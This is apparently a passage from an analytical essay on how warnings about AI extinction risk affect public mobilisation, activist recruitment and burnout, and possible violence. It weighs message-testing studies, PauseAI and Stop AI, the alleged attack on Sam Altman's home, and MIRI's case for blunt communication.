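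Jobs was the most effective theme, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade to act. Even the winning message might persuade almost nobody. People also overestimate what they will do, as the Dutch petition against cruise missiles showed. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give some reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

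Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of a single message, in which someone described using AI as a therapist. One poorly chosen message could also have lowered the score for existential risk. The theme of weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which is a further reason for caution because it shows that people don't automatically reject a message about mass death.

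An average across the public may also be the wrong measure for a movement, which needs only a small minority of committed people. A message that most people dismiss and a few find gripping would rank near the bottom in this test, but it might recruit more activists than one that everybody mildly likes. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, themselves included, to act, but they regard such people as unusual.

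The test also doesn't compare fear with evidence, because all the messages were short and differed mainly in subject. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which seeks to mobilise the public on AI, and a third works at Blue State, a campaign agency. That gives them a professional interest in showing that better messages would help, but no obvious reason to favour messages about jobs over messages about extinction.

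Besides the fear of death, the researchers offer two explanations for the result. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unreal. People also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers treat the nuclear film *The Day After* as an exception that succeeded because millions of people still remembered the Second World War. But the film is a poor example of success, because surveys at the time found no change in viewers' policy preferences.

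The evidence from internet searches is more interesting because searching is an action, if a small one. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 warnings about extinction. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been confiding in a chatbot. This rise doesn't show that anyone went on to campaign.

### Whether to lead with extinction

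A technology entrepreneur new to AI safety turned these findings into advice for campaigners in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). The essay accepts that AI may cause a catastrophe but argues that extinction is the wrong subject for getting the public's attention. That attention matters, in its view, because companies' money wins political fights when the public ignores them, but votes can win when the public notices.

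The essay relies heavily on a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial gave 3,467 British adults material about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. The table shows the trial's scores beside the American ranking. A dash means the essay gives no score.

| Theme | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States | Social Change Lab, Britain |
|---|---|---|
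| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First | 58 |
| Children (US) or relationships (Britain) | Second | 38 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | – |
| Extinction | Last | 14 |

Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so the result is harder to dismiss as an accident of wording. Their findings are much less consistent on what campaigners should say instead. The best theme scored exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the results. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it was a seventh as effective as the best theme. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A breakdown of those signatures by theme would be the best evidence in this dispute, but the essay doesn't include one.

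The essay finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. It contrasts the 300 people at the London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which stopped the project. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The townspeople could also stop their data centre by pressuring local officials, whereas a march in London could not stop the development of AI. The petition may have attracted more people because it was more likely to work, whatever people thought of extinction. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to offer equally promising actions to people worried about extinction and people worried about data centres.

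Another of the essay's figures is doubtful. The essay cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, say this concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls.

People who want to prevent extinction will also ask whether a public angry about electricity bills would demand the right laws. The essay answers with the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful content on Instagram. Her father's campaign began with one kind of social media content, but the Online Safety Act that followed gave a regulator broad powers, which ministers have since extended. Similarly, laws to protect children from chatbots might set up testing and incident reporting that could later cover more dangerous systems. The essay describes this as its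 least proven claim. Opposition to data centres looks like a weaker route, since a company that is refused permission in one county can build in another.

Campaigners can raise different subjects with different audiences. The essay itself credits ControlAI, a campaign group, with using the risk of extinction to win the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians for AI safety measures. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that climate campaigners brought together many groups by linking immediate harms such as traffic pollution to the long-term danger. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that talk of extinction doesn't make people less concerned about present harms. It is less clear whether concern about present harms leads people to take the risk of extinction seriously. The essay assumes that a parent who gets involved because of chatbots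 will come to understand the larger risk, but it cites no study that followed such parents.

### PauseAI's case

PauseAI, founded in 2023, builds its public campaign around existential risk. It wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to control it. Its leaders think politicians have already heard good arguments but lack voters who would reward them for acting. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont told them she agreed but needed more public support.

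By mid-2026, PauseAI had a presence in more than 15 countries and claimed thousands of supporters and volunteers, having spent less than $600,000 since it began. "Supporters" could include people who joined an online group and never came back. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and several later spoke in a parliamentary debate that PauseAI had proposed. A couple of months after the letter, Google let the British government's AI Security Institute test a new model before release, which it had not done with an earlier one. PauseAI's British branch takes some credit for this, but Google may have had other reasons.

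PauseAI's leaders expect public anger about AI to produce a mass movement whether or not they take part. They fear that a movement without a precise demand would be easy to take over. A politician might use it only against foreign companies, or AI companies might accept a ban that exempted their own research. A simple demand for a pause makes such a takeover easier to spot. This is a good reason to keep the demand fixed, but it doesn't show that warning about extinction is the best way to interest people in it.

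In practice, PauseAI's recruiting is closer to what its critics recommend. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) says that job losses and autonomous weapons will motivate many people more than extinction, and describes these concerns as stepping stones. PauseAI organised the London march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against AI's existing harms and brought roughly half the marchers. One participant complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The essay therefore seems right about what brings many people in, but PauseAI has recruited them without giving up its demand for a pause.

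A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. By early 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and the London march later drew 300. PauseAI UK estimates that its protests double in size about every seven months, and it imagines a future march of a million people. A commenter on the post calculated that growing from 300 people to a million would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years. At that rate, the march would draw only about 10,000 people by February 2029, when the commenter thought AI far more capable than people might arrive.

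Besides steady doubling, PauseAI UK's scenario includes a serious but survivable AI disaster that brings most of the million people onto the streets. The organisation's task until then is to be ready. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes a training event where volunteers prepared by practising lobbying, making signs and learning from organisers who kept returning to the same representatives. Such training should raise perceived efficacy, which most warnings about AI don't address.

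### After September 2026

Coxon's resignation gave PauseAI some of the public attention it had been preparing for. Within about a week, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, wrote in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* of an "explosion of interest" in AI safety and asked people who work in the field to put everything else aside for a few days. Unlike Coxon's post, this urgent appeal told readers exactly what to do: brief journalists and politicians, attend protests and speak out online. Fournes gave no figures for new members or donations, so his account can't show how many people joined after reading about Coxon.

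Protest turnout is a rough measure of how far public concern turns into action. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reports about a hundred people protesting in the rain outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November, the day the company went public. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also mentions a protest in New York that coincided with the share sale.

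The San Francisco protest, held ten weeks after Coxon's post, drew a hundred people, a third of the London turnout. This suggests that the attention had not yet produced large crowds. It doesn't show that interest had fallen, because the organisers planned the protest only a couple of days in advance and London has a larger and older protest group. Some people may have called their representatives or given money instead, but nobody can tell without counts of calls and donations from before and after September.

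### Moral shocks, anger and identity

Research on social movements has found that people usually join through someone they know, which helps explain why a warning can reach many people but recruit few. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having more activist experience and closer ties to other participants. PauseAI cites this research as a reason to invest in local groups, since a viral post reaches mostly strangers.

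People who know nobody in a movement sometimes join it after a "moral shock", an event or piece of information that outrages them so much that they become inclined to act. The sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen described this in 1995, in a comparison of animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters. Moral shocks, such as photographs of experiments on animals, mattered more in recruiting the animal rights protesters, while friends and existing networks mattered more in recruiting the anti-nuclear protesters. Jasper and Poulsen surveyed only people who had joined, so their results can't show how many others were equally outraged by the same photographs but did not join.

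AI has already produced some shocks of this kind. Social Change Lab, in Waging Nonviolence (2025), gives the example of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. San Francisco banned the technology in 2019, the year before his arrest, so Social Change Lab is wrong to include it among the cities where activists used his case to force a ban. His case did give campaigners elsewhere someone to blame and an identifiable victim, which an extinction that hasn't happened can't provide.

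Anger seems to matter more than fear in turning concern into action. The essay reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement?* (Lubag, 2024) reports that anger about climate change often spurs activism and support for policy, but doesn't necessarily lead people to change their own habits. That limitation matters less for AI, where people can do little about the danger except act politically. These findings are mostly correlational, and people who are already active may get angrier because they follow the news more closely.

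Anger may also work better alongside hope. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. The interventions that increased climate advocacy the most produced both negative feelings, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. As in Roniger's experiment, the researchers could not assign emotions directly, so the emotions may not have caused the increase. The result still fits the research on efficacy, because people are more likely to feel hopeful when they think they can win.

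A warning about extinction can provoke anger if it accuses someone. Coxon's post accused two companies of a wrong they are committing now, which gives readers a target for their anger. Trippenbach and colleagues' test grouped messages by subject, so it can't show how an accusation of recklessness would compare with a description of the danger.

Group identity also affects whether people act. In 2008 the psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 research results on collective action and found that people were more likely to take part if they felt a sense of injustice, believed their group could succeed or identified with the group. Identifying with a movement had a stronger effect than identifying with a disadvantaged group. Extinction would affect everyone, but being human doesn't make people feel part of a movement. Knowing that others agree may help. Flinders University's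 *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026) describes research in which moral conviction drove people towards everyday activism and more radical action, especially when they believed others shared their values.

The November protest in San Francisco shows how identity can also hold activists back. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) complains that the protest was far too friendly to the company. Some signs had inside jokes, and one reminded Anthropic of its promise not to push the frontier of AI. A speaker shouted "shut it down!", then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only AI that builds more capable AI. Some protesters liked the people who worked at Anthropic. Tadepalli thinks a reporter would have seen a family quarrel and missed the urgency.

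*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who on 2 December was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. The gap is partly deliberate, because PauseAI rules out violence and wants its protests to look respectable enough for ordinary people to join.

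## Whom alarm recruits and how they fare

Callender, the hunger striker outside Anthropic's headquarters, is one of the few people who have made serious personal sacrifices in response to warnings about AI. A movement that depends on a small minority needs to know who those people are, how long they stay involved, and what they do if they decide peaceful campaigning has failed. A message could recruit well and still harm the movement if the recruits soon burn out or one of them attacks somebody.

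### Routes into the field

The best figures on recruitment come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of the first people to work on AI risk came from it. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,000 members of the movement in 2020, and roughly half said the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. The most common way they had first heard of effective altruism was from someone they knew, but this accounted for only about one in six. Around 70% were men, and the median age was 27.

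The survey asked which channels brought people in, not what they felt at the time. Someone who first heard about AI risk from a friend may have found the argument convincing, been frightened by it, or liked the friend's company. The survey also reached only people who were still involved, so it can't show whether frightened recruits leave sooner than others. There is even less data on AI safety specifically. The closest thing to a test of whether argument recruits people is Gates' interviews with AI researchers, a minority of whom reported doing something new in their work afterwards.

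Members of Stop AI have been open about their fear. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 to block the doors of AI companies and, if necessary, go to jail for it. *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes Kirchner as saying that extinction was "the primary emotional thing driving us". The group's slogans included "AI Will Kill Us All". It had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, but any group that asks people to get arrested will be small, regardless of its slogans.

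Earlier activism, as well as fear, led the founders to start their group. Both had belonged to PauseAI, and Reichstadter, a jeweller, had already protested about abortion and the climate. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. That background fits McAdam's findings about the Freedom Summer volunteers.

### The 2022 debate about the pitch

Effective altruists (EAs) used to introduce existential risk (x-risk) through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority because so many people could live in it. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued against this in a post called "Simplify EA Pitches to 'Holy Shit, X-Risk'". Nanda thought that people have reason enough to act under most moral views if they believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in their lifetime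 and that engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda therefore considered the philosophy a distraction.

The arithmetic supports him, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million deaths on average. People can care about those deaths without a theory about future generations.

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion that April in "Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk". He argued that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the present rarely disagree about what to do, and that it is simpler to tell newcomers that they and everyone they know might die. The two views do differ in some cases, such as a disaster that kills 99% of people. For someone who counts only the living, this is almost as bad as extinction, but for a longtermist it is far less bad if the survivors recover.

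Without the philosophy, the pitch depends entirely on the probabilities. A listener who doubts the 1% has no other reason to join, so the speaker has to argue for that figure. Nanda sketched short arguments for both risks, so his pitch is as evidence-driven as the old one, though blunter. It also requires much less certainty than "AI Will Kill Us All".

Part of the disagreement is about who would respond. An introduction about future generations attracts people who enjoy moral philosophy and puts off practical people who might be better at engineering or politics. But someone who joins to work out how to do the most good can switch causes if pandemics turn out to be more dangerous than AI, whereas someone who joins because AI might kill their family may find that hard to accept. That would be a drawback for effective altruism, which is supposed to choose its causes by comparing them, but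 it matters less to a protest group with one demand.

A short, startling pitch might also select for people who accept startling claims too easily, but a speaker who invites questions and answers them could equally attract sceptics. Neither side had tracked recruits who heard different pitches to see who stayed or did useful work.

### Living in an emergency

The mood among people who worked on AI risk was unusually dark in 2022. In April Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, wrote in a post that humanity was so unlikely to survive that his readers should aim to "die with dignity". Later that year two founders of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking for many people in the field, wrote about how such beliefs affect the people who hold them.

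Anna Salamon asked in July what people should change about their lives in response to an "emergency". In a real emergency, people drop everything that only helps in the long run. Someone driving an injured friend to hospital is right to skip lunch and ignore their email, because the journey is short and they know where the hospital is. The danger from AI could last for years, and nobody knows how to remove it. Salamon argued that people who treat it like the drive to hospital give up friendships, rest and idle curiosity, which they need to think of anything new.

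Her argument is stronger for research than for politics. A campaigner with a committee vote on Thursday knows what to do and can rest afterwards. Problems start when every week has such a vote, or when appeals like Fournes's in September become routine.

The other founder, who writes as Valentine, went further in "Here's the exit" that November. He claimed that some people who worry about AI are using it to explain a fear that began somewhere else. In his account, they feel this fear in their bodies, read and think obsessively to escape the feeling, and find more reasons to be afraid. As a test, he argued that people whose bodies react as though their survival depended on the next few minutes are misperceiving the situation, because nothing about AI requires them to act that fast. He advised them to stop, calm down, and only then return to the problem, if it still seemed worth working on.

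The test detects panic well, but it can't show whether the danger is real. A calm person and a terrified one could both believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and both be right. Valentine's larger claim about where the fear comes from is hard to check, because he could interpret a reader's denial as another symptom. He and Salamon drew on their own experience and on people they had met, and neither offered figures.

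Some experimental evidence supports the milder claim that fear affects judgement. In Rodriguez's study, frightening content changed how people judged the quality of the arguments. But the study does not show that years of worry make someone a worse researcher.

### Distress and burnout

Data on distress come mainly from research on climate change. In a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published in 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and more than 45% said their feelings about it interfered with their daily lives. Most of these people were not activists, so such distress can be common among people whom no movement has recruited. A campaign therefore cannot assume that it caused its members' distress.

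Joining a campaign might even help protect anxious people from depression, because they are acting with others. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 young American adults and found that climate anxiety was less strongly linked to symptoms of depression among those who took part in collective action. But people who are already depressed may lack the energy to campaign, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

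The education scholar Paul Gorski (2019) interviewed 30 American racial justice activists who had experienced burnout, and they blamed conflict with other activists as well as the strain of the work. If this also holds for AI activism, the tone of a group's meetings might affect who stays as much as the tone of its leaflets does.

The evidence about AI campaigners is mostly testimony, much of it about Kirchner. Friends said that he seemed to suffer under the belief that AI would almost certainly end human life, and that he often talked about it killing his sister. Wynd Kaufmyn, another Stop AI organiser, said he had "the weight of the world on his shoulders". A fellow activist who sympathised with him said that the indifference she met when she protested against nuclear weapons in her youth had left her deeply depressed. Reporters sought out these accounts because something had gone badly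 wrong, so they are weak evidence of how the average volunteer feels. No published study seems to have followed people who joined the movement out of fear and people who joined for other reasons to compare how many in each group burned out or left.

### Stop AI and the loss of a founder

The crisis at Stop AI began at a planning meeting on 16 November 2025, when Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording for a demonstration and walked out. Matthew Hall, the group's recently elected leader, said that Kirchner came to him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused. By Hall's account, Kirchner apologised the next day but complained that the movement was too slow and said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Hall also said that he and others had not fully supported Kirchner's gloomy messaging, and he thought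 this had left Kirchner feeling betrayed and scared.

Stop AI expelled Kirchner and warned the police. On 21 November he missed a court hearing over an earlier protest, and members found his home unlocked with his phone and laptop still there. They alerted the AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed. Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that people who called the police that day said he had threatened to "murder people" at the offices. Stop AI said in a statement, which Techdirt reproduces, that it knew of no specific threat.

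A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed the hearing. He was still missing in April 2026, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that nobody in the group had seen him since he vanished. The article covers the trial of Kaufmyn, who had joined a sit-in on 22 February 2025 at which protesters chained and locked OpenAI's front door. In June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted her. Her offence was obstructive but not violent, and it differs in kind from the threats that callers attributed to Kirchner.

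### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside.

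The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a document titled "Your Last Warning" that officers say they found on the accused man. It contained an argument for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, a list of names and addresses, and an appeal for others to join in. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he had also written about "our impending extinction".

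Both protest groups had come across him online. Goldman reports that he joined PauseAI's public chat server two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence and he never had a role in the organisation. Stop AI says he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

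He faces state and federal charges. The Next Web (2026) reports that in May he pleaded not guilty in state court to two counts of attempted murder and nine other charges, which carry from 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. His lawyer calls the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

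At the most recent hearing with published details, on 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Moreno-Gama's lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. His diagnosis made him eligible to apply for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing that. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the police had meanwhile been trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, in case she had helped him.

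### The case that rhetoric causes violence

A week after the attack, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him criticising both people who promise a life of leisure and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity. Lehane didn't explain how the talk leads to violence, and OpenAI would benefit from quieter critics.

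The terrorism researcher Jordyn Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, an article for Tech Policy Press, that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Her examples include Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with bombs because he thought modern technology was a disaster for humanity. She also cites the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths that broke away from the online community where many people first discussed AI risk.

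Weiss-Blatt had made a similar argument before either incident. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether the Stop AI movement was "creating the next Unabomber". She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. The events of the following 16 months count in favour of her prediction, although the man accused of the attack had never joined Stop AI.

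The argument works only if the attacker believed that AI threatened humanity with extinction. There is good evidence that Moreno-Gama did. In addition to his writings, there is a podcast interview, mentioned by Abrams, in which he said before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. But fear of extinction isn't the only motive for violence over AI. Earlier that April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "no data centers". The Zizians are a poor example too, because the dead include a landlord and a border patrol agent but no heads of AI companies.

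It must also be true that he wouldn't have attacked anyone without the belief, which is much harder to establish. If he was psychotic, he might have seized on some other danger in the absence of the warnings, and nobody can test that. The prosecution's evidence of planning, such as the list of addresses, doesn't exclude psychosis. A court may eventually decide what he intended, but it doesn't need to decide what he would have done if people had talked about AI differently.

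Abrams' comparisons don't fill the gap, because she looks only at apocalyptic believers who became violent. In a 2022 poll she cites, nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is more than 100 million people, and almost all of them are peaceful.

### Rarity and responsibility

Belief that AI is likely to cause extinction is likewise almost useless for predicting who will become violent. The Argument's poll found that 27% of American registered voters hold this belief. If that is right, they number more than 40 million, and prosecutors have accused one person of trying to kill an AI executive because of that belief.

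The warnings can do harm even if they rarely lead to violence. If they led only one believer in ten million to violence, they would still produce about four attackers in a group of that size. A speaker who reaches millions has to consider the effect on the least stable of them, although the same is true of people who speak angrily about abortion, immigration or war. The speaker also has to weigh the possible harm against the benefit of warning everyone else, which depends mostly on whether the danger is real.

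Activists reply that their organisations forbid violence. PauseAI counts property damage as violence and doesn't let volunteers break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says she expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI reported its co-founder to the police. These rules are good evidence against the charge that the groups encourage attacks, but weaker evidence about the effects of the message, because someone can accept the warning and ignore the rules or leave the group. Moreno-Gama apparently left when Stop AI told him that talking about violence would get him banned.

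Not all activists have kept to the spirit of the rules, either. Weiss-Blatt found a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI says it removed him in 2025.

Another reply is that AI executives talk the same way. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, points out that in 2015 Altman had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk spoke in 2014 of "summoning the demon", and in January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up". It is therefore unfair for the companies to blame only activists. But such language could still be dangerous, and if it is, the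 executives share the responsibility.

Many people who cheered the attack online may not have been thinking about extinction. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, quotes comments such as "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG". Alex Hanna, who studies the social effects of AI, told her that most people who are angry about AI are ordinary consumers who feel that the companies broke their promises. Talking less about extinction would do little to reduce that anger.

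### What speakers could change

Abrams wants discussion of AI to rest on "facts and not fear", but a calm tone might do little to prevent violence. In her account, people turn to violence because they think everything is at stake. The statement "AI could kill everyone" tells them that as clearly in a dry report as in a frightening speech. Companies and researchers could avoid saying so only by hiding what they believe, and Abrams wants them to be open about the risks.

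Certainty and deadlines are easier to give up. In October 2024 Kirchner said on a podcast that he was willing to be arrested because a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". That reasoning works if death is certain and close, but not if the risk is 10% over a decade, because he would then have a 90% chance of living with the record. A speaker who gives honest probabilities makes this kind of reasoning harder without playing down the danger.

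Accusations of murder may be riskier still. Stop AI described OpenAI's work as the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Most people think violence is justified to stop a murder in progress, so a listener who takes the phrase literally could conclude that violence against OpenAI is justified, which Stop AI rejects. Accusations also provoke anger, which seems to bring people into movements, so campaigners have a reason to keep making them. They could accuse a company of recklessness or of breaking a promise without suggesting that its staff are killers.

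People may also be less likely to turn to violence if they think peaceful methods can work. Platformer argues that voters who believe they can restrain AI companies through laws have less reason to attack them, and criticises OpenAI for lobbying against such laws. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Kirchner's reported complaint that nonviolence wasn't working fits this explanation, but one man's remark during a crisis is weak evidence. After the attack on Altman's home, Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organising had become more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

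## How organisations choose between alarm and restraint

Organisations that warn about AI often explain their choice of tone. Some think a softened warning gives people a false picture of the danger. Others think a warning that goes beyond the evidence uses up the limited trust people have in them. Part of this disagreement comes from their different views of how likely a catastrophe is.

### The case for bluntness

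The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy explaining why it makes this demand so bluntly. Its argument has four premises, though it leaves the third unstated:

1. AI more capable than people will kill everyone if companies build it before anyone knows how to align it.
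2. A speaker who believes this but says something milder misstates that belief.
3. Audiences take a mild warning as a sign that the danger is mild.
4. Governments will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that everyone's life is at stake.

MIRI concludes that it should say what it believes without softening it. It says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but water down the message in public. It also thinks that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and notice when someone is manipulating them. Its main reason is that politicians usually compromise, and it fears that they would weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it no longer worked. Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility for later. It declined, accepting that some people might discount it or stop inviting it for a while.

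The second premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't favour alarm in general. Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or less, and one who followed MIRI's example and said so would sound much calmer than MIRI does. Candour also includes telling listeners how unusual a belief is. MIRI admits that it doesn't expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts, which a legislator would want to know.

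One reader who replied to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on the forum LessWrong liked its honesty but disputed its first premise. The reader said that Yudkowsky lacks a good record of predicting AI progress and avoids being tested by claiming that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. Another reader answered that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. That is true, but climate scientists have physical models that they can check against past climates, and nobody has a comparable model of what superintelligent AI would do.

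The third premise has some support. Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls one who assured her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. People who assume that somebody is in charge may well take a calm warning as confirmation that they are right. In Roniger's experiment, too, readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause.

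The fourth premise is a guess about politics, and acting on it could do harm if it is wrong. A legislator who will never believe that everyone is going to die might still vote for compulsory safety tests. MIRI partly allows for this by making a smaller request, that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", the rules and controls they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they later chose to.

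### The case for restraint

The people who advised MIRI to be diplomatic were relying on a different argument:

1. People with the power to act give a campaigner only limited trust.
2. The evidence on catastrophic risk from AI is uncertain.
3. If a campaigner claims more than the evidence supports, some of these people will notice and stop listening.
4. The campaigner can't reduce the risk without them.

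On this view, a campaigner should claim no more than the evidence supports. The third premise is the most doubtful. Roniger's readers found the frightening article less credible, and the crying-wolf argument suggests that campaigners may lose more credibility when their predictions fail. But campaigners can misjudge what their audience will tolerate. Staff in the British Parliament told ControlAI that no politician would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians signed one.

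Restraint can also mislead. A campaigner who is convinced of disaster but says "we're really not sure" misstates their own view. If many organisations each soften their message for sensible reasons, a politician who hears them all may conclude that nobody is very worried. This is a good reason for some organisations, though not necessarily all, to be blunt.

The uncertainty in the second premise limits what anyone can say will happen, but it still allows many frightening statements about what might. For example, "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and several companies are trying to build one" is supported by the evidence, and many people would find it more disturbing than a confident prediction they could dismiss.

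MIRI has its own strict standards of evidence. It looks for writers who use only valid arguments, and has found few who can also write well. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a staff member blames these standards for how little the team had published in six months, and writes, "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". MIRI and its critics both want to be credible, but they disagree about whether an extreme claim, carefully argued, makes a speaker less credible.

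### When frightening people is fair

Arousing fear is not manipulative in itself, because fear can be right or wrong in roughly the way a belief can. It is right when a danger is real, serious and likely enough to matter. A driver who feels nothing on learning that her brakes have failed has not grasped the danger, and a passenger who frightens her by pointing it out has helped her.

On one common account in philosophy, a speaker manipulates people by trying to give them beliefs, desires or feelings that the speaker regards as unfitting. By this standard, an executive who feigns dread to impress investors is manipulating them, but a MIRI employee who expects everyone to die is not, even if the expectation is wrong. This standard is too lenient, because people can use dishonest methods in a cause they sincerely believe in. A second test is whether the audience's fear depends on the evidence.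 A description of an experiment should frighten people less if they learn that the experiment was flawed, whereas ominous music will frighten them just as much whatever the evidence is.

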